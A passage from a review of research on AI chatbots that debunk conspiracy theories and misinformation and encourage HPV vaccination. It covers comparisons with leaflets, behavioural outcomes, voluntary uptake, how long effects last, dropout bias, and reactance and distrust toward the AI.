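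The minimum reading time may have made the leaflet look more effective than it would be outside the study. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal acknowledges that not every hesitant parent would choose to spend three minutes on a government web page. Participants spent 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet, although they didn't have to.

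*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a similar result from a much larger trial by the group that ran the 2024 conspiracy experiments. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised these intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points.

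The AI's lead over the brochure was not statistically significant in either case. Based on the published p-values, the true difference could be anything from about 1 point in the brochure's favour to about 5 in the AI's. In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, the AI was about 4 points ahead, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure and averaged twelve with the chatbot. In the larger trial, the AI was more likely to produce jumps of over 30 points, which could mean it suits a minority of people especially well, though Xu and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

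In the trial *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a chatbot and a single AI-written message each beat expert-written patient material by 4 to 5 points on willingness to take a stool test, but neither beat it on willingness to have a colonoscopy.

| Topic | People | Effect compared with an unrelated chat or no message | Effect compared with a fixed text |
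|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | 472 | Belief −7.0 | −5.6 (fact list) |
| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | Belief −7.5 | −6.5 (fact list) |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Belief −13.1 | −9.3 (bare verdict) |
| 2020 election fraud | 1,802 | Belief lower | Belief lower (bare verdict) |
| Climate reservations | 1,947 | Conviction lower | Consensus message had no significant effect |
| HPV vaccine, US trial | 7,368 | Intention +9.7 (sons), +7.7 (daughters) | +1.7 and +2.2, not significant (brochure) |
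| HPV vaccine, three countries | 1,297 | Intention higher, d = 0.48 (default chatbot) | No better (official material) |

The AI clearly beat the fixed texts on conspiracy theories but not on vaccines. One likely reason is that parents' worries about vaccines, like objections to genetically modified food, are predictable enough for a leaflet to cover. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou et al., 2025), 89% of the Chinese parents who used an HPV chatbot asked about safety or side effects.

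Reasons for believing a conspiracy theory vary far more. In the antisemitism trial, 112 people discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that a hidden group is deliberately changing a country's ethnic makeup. 60% of the claims they made in its support were unique to one person.

The fixed texts also differed in quality. The official vaccine material contained arguments for vaccination, but a list of facts about a shooting doesn't rebut any particular theory, and a bare verdict contains no argument. None of these trials compared the AI with a good written rebuttal of the participant's conspiracy theory.

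### Why values may respond differently

Most political opinions combine factual claims with values. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because one thinks it deters murder or because one thinks murderers deserve to die, and only the first is a question for data. An AI with good evidence on deterrence can correct the factual claim without changing the opinion if the person cares mostly about what murderers deserve. Wood and Porter saw the same pattern with ordinary corrections.

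An LLM could appeal to values directly, but there is little evidence that this helps. In the election-fraud experiments, tailoring the case to people's values had no detectable added effect. But those experiments tested a factual claim and used values only to present the case, so they are weak evidence about disputes over values themselves. In the climate dialogues, the AI rarely appealed to values, and belief changed less when it did, though this is only a correlation.

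Opinions based on values can still change. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, AIs shifted people's preferences between candidates, mainly when they could use facts. A voter can keep the same values and learn something new about which candidate serves them. But while weakening someone's belief that the moon landing was faked is debiasing, a ten-point shift in that experiment is persuasion, because there is no correct candidate.

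### Other people, countries and languages

Nearly all the conspiracy experiments recruited Americans from online survey panels. Political party did not reliably change the effect in the experiments on Trump and Kirk or in the one on antisemitism. In the climate dialogues, Republicans moved less than Democrats and independents, but their reservations still weakened substantially.

Trust in an AI assistant may vary more than these averages suggest. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check climate claims. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, were younger, or knew ChatGPT well found both the claims and its answers more credible. Its answers were therefore less credible to people who doubted the consensus, who had the most to learn from them.

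The evidence from outside the United States covers scattered topics, including the HPV trials in Canada, the UK and China, the Australian climate experiments, and Lin and colleagues' work on the Polish election. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined persuasion by an LLM entirely in Hebrew, but on everyday opinions rather than false beliefs. These studies make it unlikely that the method works only on Americans, but they don't show whether an LLM can rebut a local conspiracy theory in a language with little reliable material online. In such a language, the LLM would probably have less to draw on and make more mistakes.

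### From changed minds to changed behaviour

The two vaccine trials that followed parents' actions had almost opposite results. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, intentions rose, but neither the chatbots nor the official material increased the share of parents who reported vaccinating their child within 45 days. The 2025 analysis also found no increase in clicks on a link to book a pharmacy appointment or in donations to an immunisation charity. These parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating averaged 28 out of 100 at the start, so even a ten-point rise left most of them far from deciding to vaccinate.

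Hou and colleagues randomly chose half of 180 school classes in China and gave the students' parents access to an HPV chatbot for two weeks. Parents in the other classes received the usual vaccine promotion. The final analysis covered 2,671 parents.

| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or appointment made | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
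| Consulted a health professional | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate (before → after) | 74.3% → 70.9% | 72.1% → 68.1% |

Most of the gain was in appointments. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received the vaccine by the end. The share of willing parents fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the chatbot apparently didn't persuade many opponents. It seems more likely to have helped parents who were already willing, by answering questions about price, eligibility and where to book, and by prompting them to see a doctor. A good leaflet with a booking number might have done the same, but we can't tell from the trial because the control group received nothing new.

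Results for other measures of behaviour are also mixed. The climate dialogue increased donations to a climate charity more than the consensus message did. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no effect on support for political violence, but support was already very low, about 12 out of 100 in the control group. Nobody has shown that a person who loses some confidence in a conspiracy theory also stops spreading it.

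### People who have to choose to talk to it

Participants in most of these trials encountered the chatbot during a paid survey they had agreed to take. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) warns that an intervention is far less effective in practice if people won't use it outside a paid study. It also cites a rise in the share of US adults who have used ChatGPT, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. But those figures include people who use it only for tasks like writing emails, so they don't show how many would choose to have it challenge their beliefs.

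The best data on voluntary use come from debunkbot.com, which had over 30,000 visitors between September 2024 and January 2025. Dollman's weekly charts suggest that roughly a tenth finished a conversation. About a third of those who finished refused to share their data, and Dollman suspects that these distrustful people are the ones researchers would most like to study.

Low uptake can easily cancel out a large effect. Suppose a campaign sends 1,000 believers to such a site, 100 finish the dialogue, and their belief falls by 12 points. The average fall across all 1,000 is 1.2 points. A short article that lowers belief by only 4 points would produce an average fall of 1.6 points if 400 of them read it. All these numbers are invented except the 10% completion rate, and believers might well finish less often than the site's visitors, who are mostly curious and highly educated.

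Uptake was much higher in the Chinese trial, where 81% of parents in the chatbot group used the chatbot. But these parents had been recruited by class teachers and had agreed to take part in a study about a decision they were facing anyway. Even so, a typical user logged in once, for about three minutes.

Sceptics may be harder to attract because they tend to avoid the subject. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science*, an LLM rewrote climate headlines to fit sceptics' outlook better while keeping them accurate. Across 2,000 participants using a mock social media feed, the new headlines led to more bookmarks and upvotes, especially among the most sceptical. Keeping people in a conversation is also a problem, because people who aren't paid to take part can leave a chat that disappoints them. In an early study described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's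 *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, sceptics came away more supportive of the scientific consensus but disappointed with the chat.

Rabb and colleagues suggest advertising the chatbots, asking trusted people to recommend them, or building them into search engines and social media. They also worry that conspiracy believers could see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy. In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello link to public versions for conspiracy theories, climate change and HPV, but a public link doesn't bring in people who would rather avoid the argument.

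Ordinary assistants avoid part of this problem, because people already ask them about the news. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the claims and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, though they reach people who never meant to consult a chatbot. The test covered only the answers, so we don't know how many people who believed the claims would have asked about them, or changed their minds after reading the reply.

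## How long the effects last

Most of the results so far come from questions people answered within minutes of an intervention. Some research teams also questioned their participants again weeks or months later. Their results ranged from no fading to the loss of nearly the whole effect. But the teams waited different lengths of time, sometimes asked about different beliefs, and usually lost some participants before the follow-up.

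### Calculating retention for one experiment

The election prebunking experiment has most of the numbers needed to calculate how much of its effect lasted. Linegar and colleagues surveyed the voters again between 11 and 15 November 2024, one to three weeks after the first session and just after the presidential election. 4,385 of the original 5,432 voters answered.

In the first session, everyone read articles promoting election rumours. Belief in those rumours rose by about 0.19 points out of 10 among voters who had seen neutral material first, and fell by about 0.13 among those who had received a prebunk. At the second survey, the estimated difference between the groups was 0.20 points.

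immediate effect = −0.13 − 0.19 = −0.32

remaining effect = −0.20

retention = −0.20 / −0.32 = 63%

The standard errors of the two effects are 0.054 and 0.079. If we treat the estimates as independent, the 95% interval for retention is roughly 10% to 115%. The real interval is probably narrower, because mostly the same people contributed to both estimates. Even so, we can't tell from these data whether the prebunk had lost most of its strength or none of it.

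The effect on rumours that the prebunk did not cover faded less, from 0.48 points to 0.44. The gain in confidence in the national count halved, from 0.16 to 0.08 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Linegar and colleagues attribute this to the election result. People trust an election more when their side wins, and Republicans' confidence swung by about a full point relative to other voters'. A shift that large could easily hide what remained of the prebunk's much smaller effect.

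### AI dialogues

Costello and colleagues followed up with participants in the first of their two 2024 experiments after 10 days and again after two months. In their corrected release, they still conclude that the effect lasted. Their reanalysis used the original rules for whom to include in the follow-up, but the release's summary gives no corrected estimate for either date, so the evidence that the effect lasted is stronger than the evidence for how much of it remained.

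Rabb and colleagues contacted the participants in their antisemitism experiment again after 35 to 44 days, and 896 of 1,224 returned. Among people who had argued with the AI, average belief was 82.3 before the dialogue, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect lasted. This is lower than the 80% those averages imply because the control group's belief also fell during the wait.

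They did not get this figure from the retention formula. They used a regression that predicts each person's change at follow-up from their immediate change, holding the first rating constant. A coefficient of 1 is supposed to mean that nothing faded and 0 that everything did. However, the method can produce a positive coefficient when nobody has tried to persuade anyone. Suppose people rate a belief three times without any intervention, the ratings have the same spread each time, and any two of them correlate at r. Then

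coefficient on the second rating = r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.8, this is 0.44. It is positive because each rating is a noisy measure of a settled opinion, and two noisy measures predict the third rating better than one. A coefficient of 0.49 is therefore not enough to show that half of the AI's effect survived.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem. In this comparison, the dialogue still had a significant effect on belief in the antisemitic theories, but not on attitudes towards Jews among people who had started out hostile, although 53% of the improvement in their attitudes was estimated by the regression to have lasted. The hostile group was small, so some of the improvement may have lasted without being detected.

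The follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments tested whether an argument about one event makes people less suspicious about the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a Secret Service agent spotted a gunman hiding at Trump's golf course. Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of their original believers about this incident. Those who had argued with the AI in July had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.78).

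The follow-up to the Kirk experiment did not repeat this success. About a month after the dialogue, 872 people answered questions about a shooting at a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan. The AI and control groups differed by only half a point out of 100 in their suspicions about the shooting (−3.3 to 2.4). The AI group scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that small secret groups control world politics, but this result depends on how the analysis handles people who did not return for the follow-up.

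Using the same regression method, Costello and colleagues estimate that 12% of the change in people's beliefs about Kirk was still visible in their beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% in their general conspiracy beliefs. They call these estimates only suggestive. The percentages did not differ significantly between people who had argued with the AI and people who hadn't, as one would expect if noisy ratings produced part of them. Neither follow-up asked about the original theory again, so we don't know how long the main effect lasted in either experiment.

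In Sehgal and colleagues' vaccine trial, the rise in parents' intentions to vaccinate had not led to more reported vaccinations 45 days later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook-style refutation of common myths. The tutor did better at first but had lost much of its lead after two months. At that point, both groups still held more accurate beliefs than a neutral control group.

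The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured political opinions. British adults discussed policy issues with an AI or with human persuaders, some of them champion debaters. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month.

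### Prebunks, corrections and training

The effect of the Instagram advertisement about fearmongering seems not to have faded. Five months later, van der Linden and colleagues polled the two groups again, and the gap in correct answers was still about 22 points. But they couldn't match the answers to individual users, and think it unlikely that the same people answered both polls. Only 244 people in the video group answered the second poll, compared with 432 in the control group. If those 244 were unusually interested in the subject, they may also have remembered the video better than most viewers.

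The best follow-up on ordinary corrections is the fact-checking study from the 2020 US election, which reported that effects were still detectable after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws that claim because the code for the third survey wave mistakenly used answers from the second.

Six of the fact-checks had a third wave. Five of them worked at first, but only one still had a detectable effect in that wave. That correction was about Trump's reaction to the separation of children from their parents, and its effect had hardly faded. Two of the other five estimates were in the wrong direction. The average retention of 34% therefore combines one durable correction with five uncertain results, and a typical correction may have retained much less. According to the errata, one correction survived intact and the rest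 did not, but some of the other five may have had small remaining effects that the study could not detect.

There is less evidence from delayed tests of debiasing training. Sellier and co-authors found that people who had played a debiasing game made better decisions in a later case exercise, so some of the effect lasted. But the exercise differed from the tests in the game, so the results can't be used to calculate how much of the effect was retained.

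The closest AI equivalent with a delayed test is *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 participants. It tried to raise intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that their beliefs may be wrong. An AI-led reflection raised humility scores relative to a control group by the same amount immediately and 14 days later (Hedges' g = 0.41). But people can score higher on humility without making less biased judgments.

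People may also remember an answer without learning a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that AI dialogues reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones on their own.

| Intervention | Immediate effect | Delay | Remaining effect | Retention | Lost before follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
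| AI dialogue, conspiracy theories (2024) | −16.8 points | 10 days, 2 months | Still present | – | – |
| AI dialogue, antisemitic theories | −13.1 points | 5–6 weeks | Still significant | 49% (by regression) | 27% |
| AI dialogue, attempt on Trump | −7.0 points | 2 months | Less suspicion about a second attempt | – | 42% |
| AI dialogue, killing of Kirk | −7.5 points | 3–4 weeks | None on a new event | – | 16% |
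| AI chatbot, HPV vaccine | Higher intention | 45 days | No more vaccinations | – | – |
| AI tutor, common myths | Larger than textbook | 2 months | Smaller lead over textbook | – | – |
| AI persuasion, political opinions (2025) | Significant | 1 month | Significant | 36–42% | – |
| AI persuasion, political opinions (2026) | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points | 14% | 31% |
| AI-written prebunks, election rumours | −0.32 of 10 | 1–3 weeks | −0.20 of 10 | 63% | 19% |
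| Instagram prebunking video | 21 percentage points | 5 months | 22 percentage points | About 100% | Probably different people |
| Fact-checks, 2020 election | Significant | 1 week | Significant | 49% | – |
| Fact-checks, six with a third wave | 5 of 6 significant | Over 2 weeks | 1 of 6 significant | 34% (−7% to 76%) | – |
| AI reflection, intellectual humility | g = 0.41 | 14 days | Same | About 100% | – |

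A dash means there is no comparable figure. The immediate effects come from the full samples, except in the 2026 study of political opinions, where both figures come only from the participants who returned for the follow-up.

### Why some effects might fade faster

Inoculation may wear off because people forget the refutation. Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments by Maertens and co-authors in which memory was one of the best predictors of how quickly the effect faded, and the effects of short lessons about a single technique lasted longer than those of more complex lessons. This could help explain the Instagram result, since viewers had only one technique to remember.

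Forgetting may weaken the effect less after an AI dialogue. Someone who hears dozens of facts about the Kennedy assassination will soon forget most of them, but may still remember that they found the case for a conspiracy weaker than expected. To test this, researchers could ask people at follow-up what the AI had told them, and check whether those who remember little have returned to their old belief.

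Renewed exposure to the false claim is another likely reason the effects fade. A person who changes their mind about the moon landing may not hear another argument about it for months, whereas people hear new arguments about current policy every week. This is consistent with the large loss of effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But in that study, researchers followed up much later than in the conspiracy experiments and changed opinions instead of correcting facts, so the comparison can't show whether exposure caused the difference. Researchers could measure exposure by asking participants how often they had come across the claim since the first session.

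Psychologists have also long argued that people keep a new attitude longer if they thought carefully before adopting it. If so, fast and lengthy AI messages might produce a fragile change, because readers have little time to object. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it. For the AI, 14% of the effect remained, compared with 5% for human persuaders, whose messages were shorter and slower. But the humans' remaining effect could be anything from slightly negative to 1.9 points, so their true retention might be higher than the AI's.

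*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* considers a similar reason for the tutor's shrinking lead. The tutor's explanations may have felt clear and convincing without making students think the subject through. The paper also considers the possibility that the effect faded as it would after any single lesson. Deciding between these would require measuring how much students thought during the session.

### How dropout can look like durability

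People who found a dialogue persuasive may be more willing to return for a second survey than people it annoyed. In an invented example, 100 people argue with an AI and 100 have a control conversation. Everyone starts at 80 on the belief scale, and the control group stays there. The AI persuades half of its group, and those people later lose half of their change.

| AI group | People | Belief just after | Belief two months later | People who return |
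|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 50 | 56 | 68 | 50 |
| Not persuaded | 50 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Average or total | 100 | 68 | 74 | 60 |

The immediate effect is 12 points and the true remaining effect is 6, so retention is 50%. But the researchers measure only the 60 people who return, whose average belief is 70, so they would calculate a remaining effect of 10 points and a retention of 83%.

Comparing the two groups' return rates would not reveal the problem. If a random 60 people from the control group also came back, dropout would be 40% in each group and the result would be just as wrong. Rabb and colleagues report that return rates did not differ between their groups, which is reassuring only if similar kinds of people returned in each group.

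Calculating the immediate effect from only the people who return partly corrects this. In the example, their average just after the dialogue was 60, an effect of 20 points. Ten of those points remained at follow-up, which gives the correct retention of 50%. Hackenburg and colleagues made their comparison this way. The remaining effect in points is still too large, though, because the people who came back are the ones the AI had persuaded.

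Another remedy is to give more weight to participants who return from groups that rarely do. Only one in five of the unpersuaded people came back, so each one who did counts five times. The weighted average is then 74, which gives the correct effect of 6 points. This works only if the researchers measured whatever made people leave. It can't correct for someone who joins a conspiracy forum a week after the dialogue and therefore ignores the second invitation.

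Something like the example seems to have happened on a small scale in the Kirk experiment. About 86% of the dialogue group and 82% of the control groups returned. In the dialogue group, those who returned had left the first session somewhat less convinced of a cover-up than those who didn't, while in the control groups the reverse was true. Weighting to correct for this reduced the dialogue's effect on general conspiracy beliefs from 3.3 points to 2.3, which was no longer significant (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 0.9). The same correction hardly changed the results of the Trump follow-up, even though many more people had dropped out of it.

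### Reminders and repeated conversations

If an effect fades because people forget the lesson, a reminder should restore some of the effect. Inoculation researchers call such a reminder a booster. Maertens and co-authors (2025) tested boosters for prebunking and found that those designed to refresh memory of the lesson made its effect last longer.

An AI assistant would be a convenient way to deliver boosters, because many people already use one every week. It could bring up last month's argument when a related claim appears in the news, or ask the user to recall why they changed their mind. None of the debunking experiments described here tested this, since each gave people only one dialogue before the follow-up.

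*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with an LLM over four weeks, and the dataset includes more than 30,000 conversational turns and measures of persuasion from each session. But the study randomly assigned people to one of four LLMs, whereas measuring a booster's effect would require assigning some people to a single conversation and others to several. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it.

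Such a trial would also need a control group that has the same number of conversations about something else, since people who talk to an assistant every week may come to trust it more whatever it tells them. The last measurement should come well after the final conversation. Otherwise a booster conversation would seem to make the effect last longer just because it took place closer to the measurement.

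## How people resist a machine that challenges them

A second conversation can only help people who are willing to have one, and many people don't change their minds after the first. In the versions of the *Just the Facts* dialogue that let the AI use arguments, about 45% of the participants who explained their reaction had not lowered their rating at all. Some found the arguments weak, and some distrusted the AI. Others may have resented the pressure, as reactance theory would predict.

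### Reactance and how researchers measure it

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. The handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* explains that the theory assumes people believe they are free to act in certain ways, and that when something threatens one of these freedoms, they often want to restore it, even if they had no wish to use it. For example, a chatbot might threaten a freedom by telling someone who blames the CIA for Kennedy's death that they "must accept" that Oswald acted alone. Researchers now divide the process into four steps.

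1. The person believes they are free to make up their own mind about the assassination.
2. The word "must" threatens that freedom.
3. The person feels reactance, a mix of anger and an urge to argue back.
4. They restore the freedom, perhaps by insisting on the theory, insulting the chatbot or closing the window.

Brehm thought that researchers could infer reactance only from its effects, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. But later researchers wrote questionnaires to measure it. The standard items, which *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reproduces, cover felt threat to freedom ("The message tried to pressure me"), anger ("This message makes me feel irritated") and negative thoughts about the message. Some studies measure counterarguing instead, for example by asking whether people looked for flaws in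 what they read.

Much of this research concerns written health advice. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pools 33 studies, found more reactance to language that threatens freedom than to milder language (r = 0.20, or a Cohen's d of about 0.4). Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health studies with a total of 10,658 participants. According to a summary by Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, people who felt more reactance were consistently less persuaded, but the link was fairly weak. A chatbot that provokes reactance could therefore still change people's minds.

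Reactance involves feeling pressured, whereas people can distrust a source or be unconvinced by it without feeling any pressure. Someone who distrusts an AI because of the company that built it may doubt its claims about Kennedy's assassination before reading them. Another person can like and trust the AI but think it has failed to explain why some witnesses heard shots from another direction.

The questionnaires don't separate these reactions well. Anyone who finds an argument weak will think unfavourably about it, and a bad argument can also be annoying. People who agree that an AI "tried to force their opinion on me", an item Ballot and colleagues used, may just be accurately describing a program instructed to persuade. Researchers can reduce the confusion by measuring trust before the conversation and by varying how forcefully the AI writes while keeping its arguments the same.

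### Why a machine might provoke less resistance, or more

People who give way in an argument may lose face. Ballot and colleagues draw on politeness theory, which distinguishes the wish for approval from the wish for autonomy, and argue that a correction can threaten both. A correction from a machine should be less threatening, because people worry less about being judged by a computer. Many people also assume that machines are impartial. In studies that Ballot and colleagues cite, Republicans considered news and fact-checks less biased when the label credited an AI. Ballot and colleagues therefore predicted that an AI would change more minds if people knew it was an AI.

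The opposite prediction depends on whom people think the machine serves. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have pointed out that LLMs may reproduce the biases of the people who wrote their training data. Someone who believes that powerful people hide the truth could easily see a large technology company's assistant as one of their tools, and might then see its politeness as part of the manipulation.

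### Telling people that the AI is human

One way to test these predictions is to keep the AI the same and change what people believe about it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants they would talk to an AI and others they would talk to an expert, implying a human. In both cases GPT-4o argued against the participant's belief for two rounds. The researchers also varied whether it wrote in a human-like style.

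Of the 955 people in the analysis, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory. The other 449 had not named one, so they discussed another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference for either kind of belief.

The study had no control conversation, so regression to the mean may explain some of both falls. The gap between the two kinds of belief is also hard to interpret, because the people who named a conspiracy theory may differ in other ways from those who didn't. These problems don't affect the comparison between the labels, because the researchers assigned them at random.

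Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one statistical model than another. It favours a model with no effect of label or style by more than 500,000 to 1. But the rival model had six extra terms, for the label, the style and all their combinations with each other and with the kind of belief. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against each would be about 9 to 1, which is solid but much weaker.

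Some people doubted the label. Among people who expected an expert, 45% later described their partner in words that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot and colleagues got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Participants who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lowered their belief by 5.9 points more than those who knew they were talking to an AI (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had predicted the opposite.

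They also measured reactance directly, on seven-point scales. People who knew they were talking to an AI felt a greater threat to their freedom (d = 0.26) and self-image (d = 0.24), and considered their partner less neutral (d = 0.52). The difference in counterarguing was not quite significant (p = .06).

| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Any conspiracy theory, or another unwarranted belief | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
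| Supposed human | An expert | A student, journalist or trainee social worker |
| Effect of the human label on belief | None detected | 5.9 points more belief change |
| Felt threat to freedom | Not reported | Somewhat higher with the AI label |

However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, which left 182. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would shrink the difference between the labels from 5.9 points to about 1.7. If they had responded like the people who knew their partner was an AI, the difference would be about 4 points. The human label probably helped, but perhaps by less than 5.9 points.

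Reactance also explains little of the difference. In a statistical model that divides the label's effect among possible causes, perceived neutrality accounts for 3.9 of the 5.9 points and felt threat to freedom for only about 0.8, which was not significant. But participants answered questions about both after the conversation, so some may have described the other party as neutral because they had just changed their minds.

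Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, which matters to them personally, and that attitudes to LLMs had become more negative by the time of their study. Either could explain why their result differs from the earlier one. Their participants also had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, and may have seen an ordinary student as more neutral than an official-sounding expert. Neither experiment supports the idea that a machine succeeds because it arouses less reactance, and the only one that measured reactance found slightly more of it with the machine.

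### How much distrust costs

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with both 2024 experiments to test whether people who distrust AI are harder to persuade. Before the conversation, all 2,594 participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust was associated with 2.1 points more belief change, relative to the control group. For people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the dialogue still lowered belief by 10.7 points (95% credible interval 8.3 to 13.1).

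Costello and colleagues describe trust as modestly helpful but not necessary. That is fair for moderate distrust, but a slope of 2.1 implies a gap of nearly 13 points between people who answer 1 and those who answer 7, about as large as the average effect of a dialogue. People who strongly distrust AI are therefore likely to change their minds by less than 10.7 points. Trust was not randomly assigned, and people who distrust AI may also distrust scientists or newspapers.

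In both *Just the Facts* experiments, conspiracy believers' trust in AI did not differ significantly from that of people who named no conspiracy theory.

DiGiuseppe and Robison created distrust experimentally in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version added true facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

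| Warning before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 |
| Biased against your party, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced belief change by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). An even-handed warning that AI systems can be biased reduced it significantly less than either partisan warning did, so suspecting that the AI favors the other side seems to matter more than knowing that it makes mistakes. Every group talked about its misconception, so some of the 1.20 fall in belief may be regression to the mean. If so, the stronger warning removed more than 28% of the true effect.

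DiGiuseppe and Robison also used an LLM to compare what participants wrote. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they became more dismissive. This looks like the counterarguing that reactance theory predicts. The researchers attribute it to party loyalty instead, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations because they did not ask whether participants felt their freedom was threatened. These participants were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

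### What unpersuaded people complained about

In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues asked everyone whose belief had not fallen why the AI's comments had failed to persuade them. Many gave reasons unrelated to reactance. Some said the AI had missed their point or repeated things they already knew. One repeatedly objected, "I wanted their sources." Some said the AI had agreed with them, although it had argued against their theory.

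Other participants distrusted the AI itself. They accused it of defending an official story or rejected the whole technology. One reported "zero trust in AI" and expected it to kill everyone. A few found the AI cold or compared it to a textbook.

Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the answers into 15 categories, nine of them for criticisms. One category covered anger, but none covered feeling pressured, so the analysis can't show how common reactance was. The question also encouraged people to criticise the arguments, so someone who disliked being corrected might have called the evidence thin, perhaps without realising why.

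Some people criticized the AI even though their belief fell. Among those whose belief fell by more than 20 points, 6% made some criticism, compared with 22% of those whose belief fell by 20 points or less.

People can also give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, so what they wrote during the conversation is useful evidence. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe their analysis of the transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments, published separately with Brown as first author. They combined statistical modelling with a close reading of how participants evaluated, engaged with and resisted the chatbot. Resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory, which fits with Costello and colleagues' finding that effects were smaller for beliefs people considered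 very important.

Some participants showed what Wardle and colleagues call negative anthropomorphism. People often trust a machine more when it seems human, but these participants attributed human faults to it, especially gullibility. One wrote that the AI took anything written down as the truth. Another complained, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This differs from suspecting that the AI serves a powerful group, because a naive machine can be honest but wrong. Citing more official reports would probably not persuade someone who thinks the AI believes them too easily.

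Some participants became angry. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," one wrote, and told the AI to take a hike. Others argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. Wardle and colleagues give these as examples but don't say how common such reactions were.

### Whether experiments miss what matters

Wardle and colleagues use the transcripts to criticise how researchers study AI persuasion. Most experiments treat the AI as the same stimulus for everyone, but each conversation differs, and so does each participant's idea of what the AI is. One participant may see it as an expert who has read everything, another as a company's spokesman. If researchers don't measure these ideas beforehand, they may credit the arguments with an effect that comes from how participants see the AI. Wardle and colleagues want interviews, longer studies and close reading of transcripts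 alongside randomised experiments.

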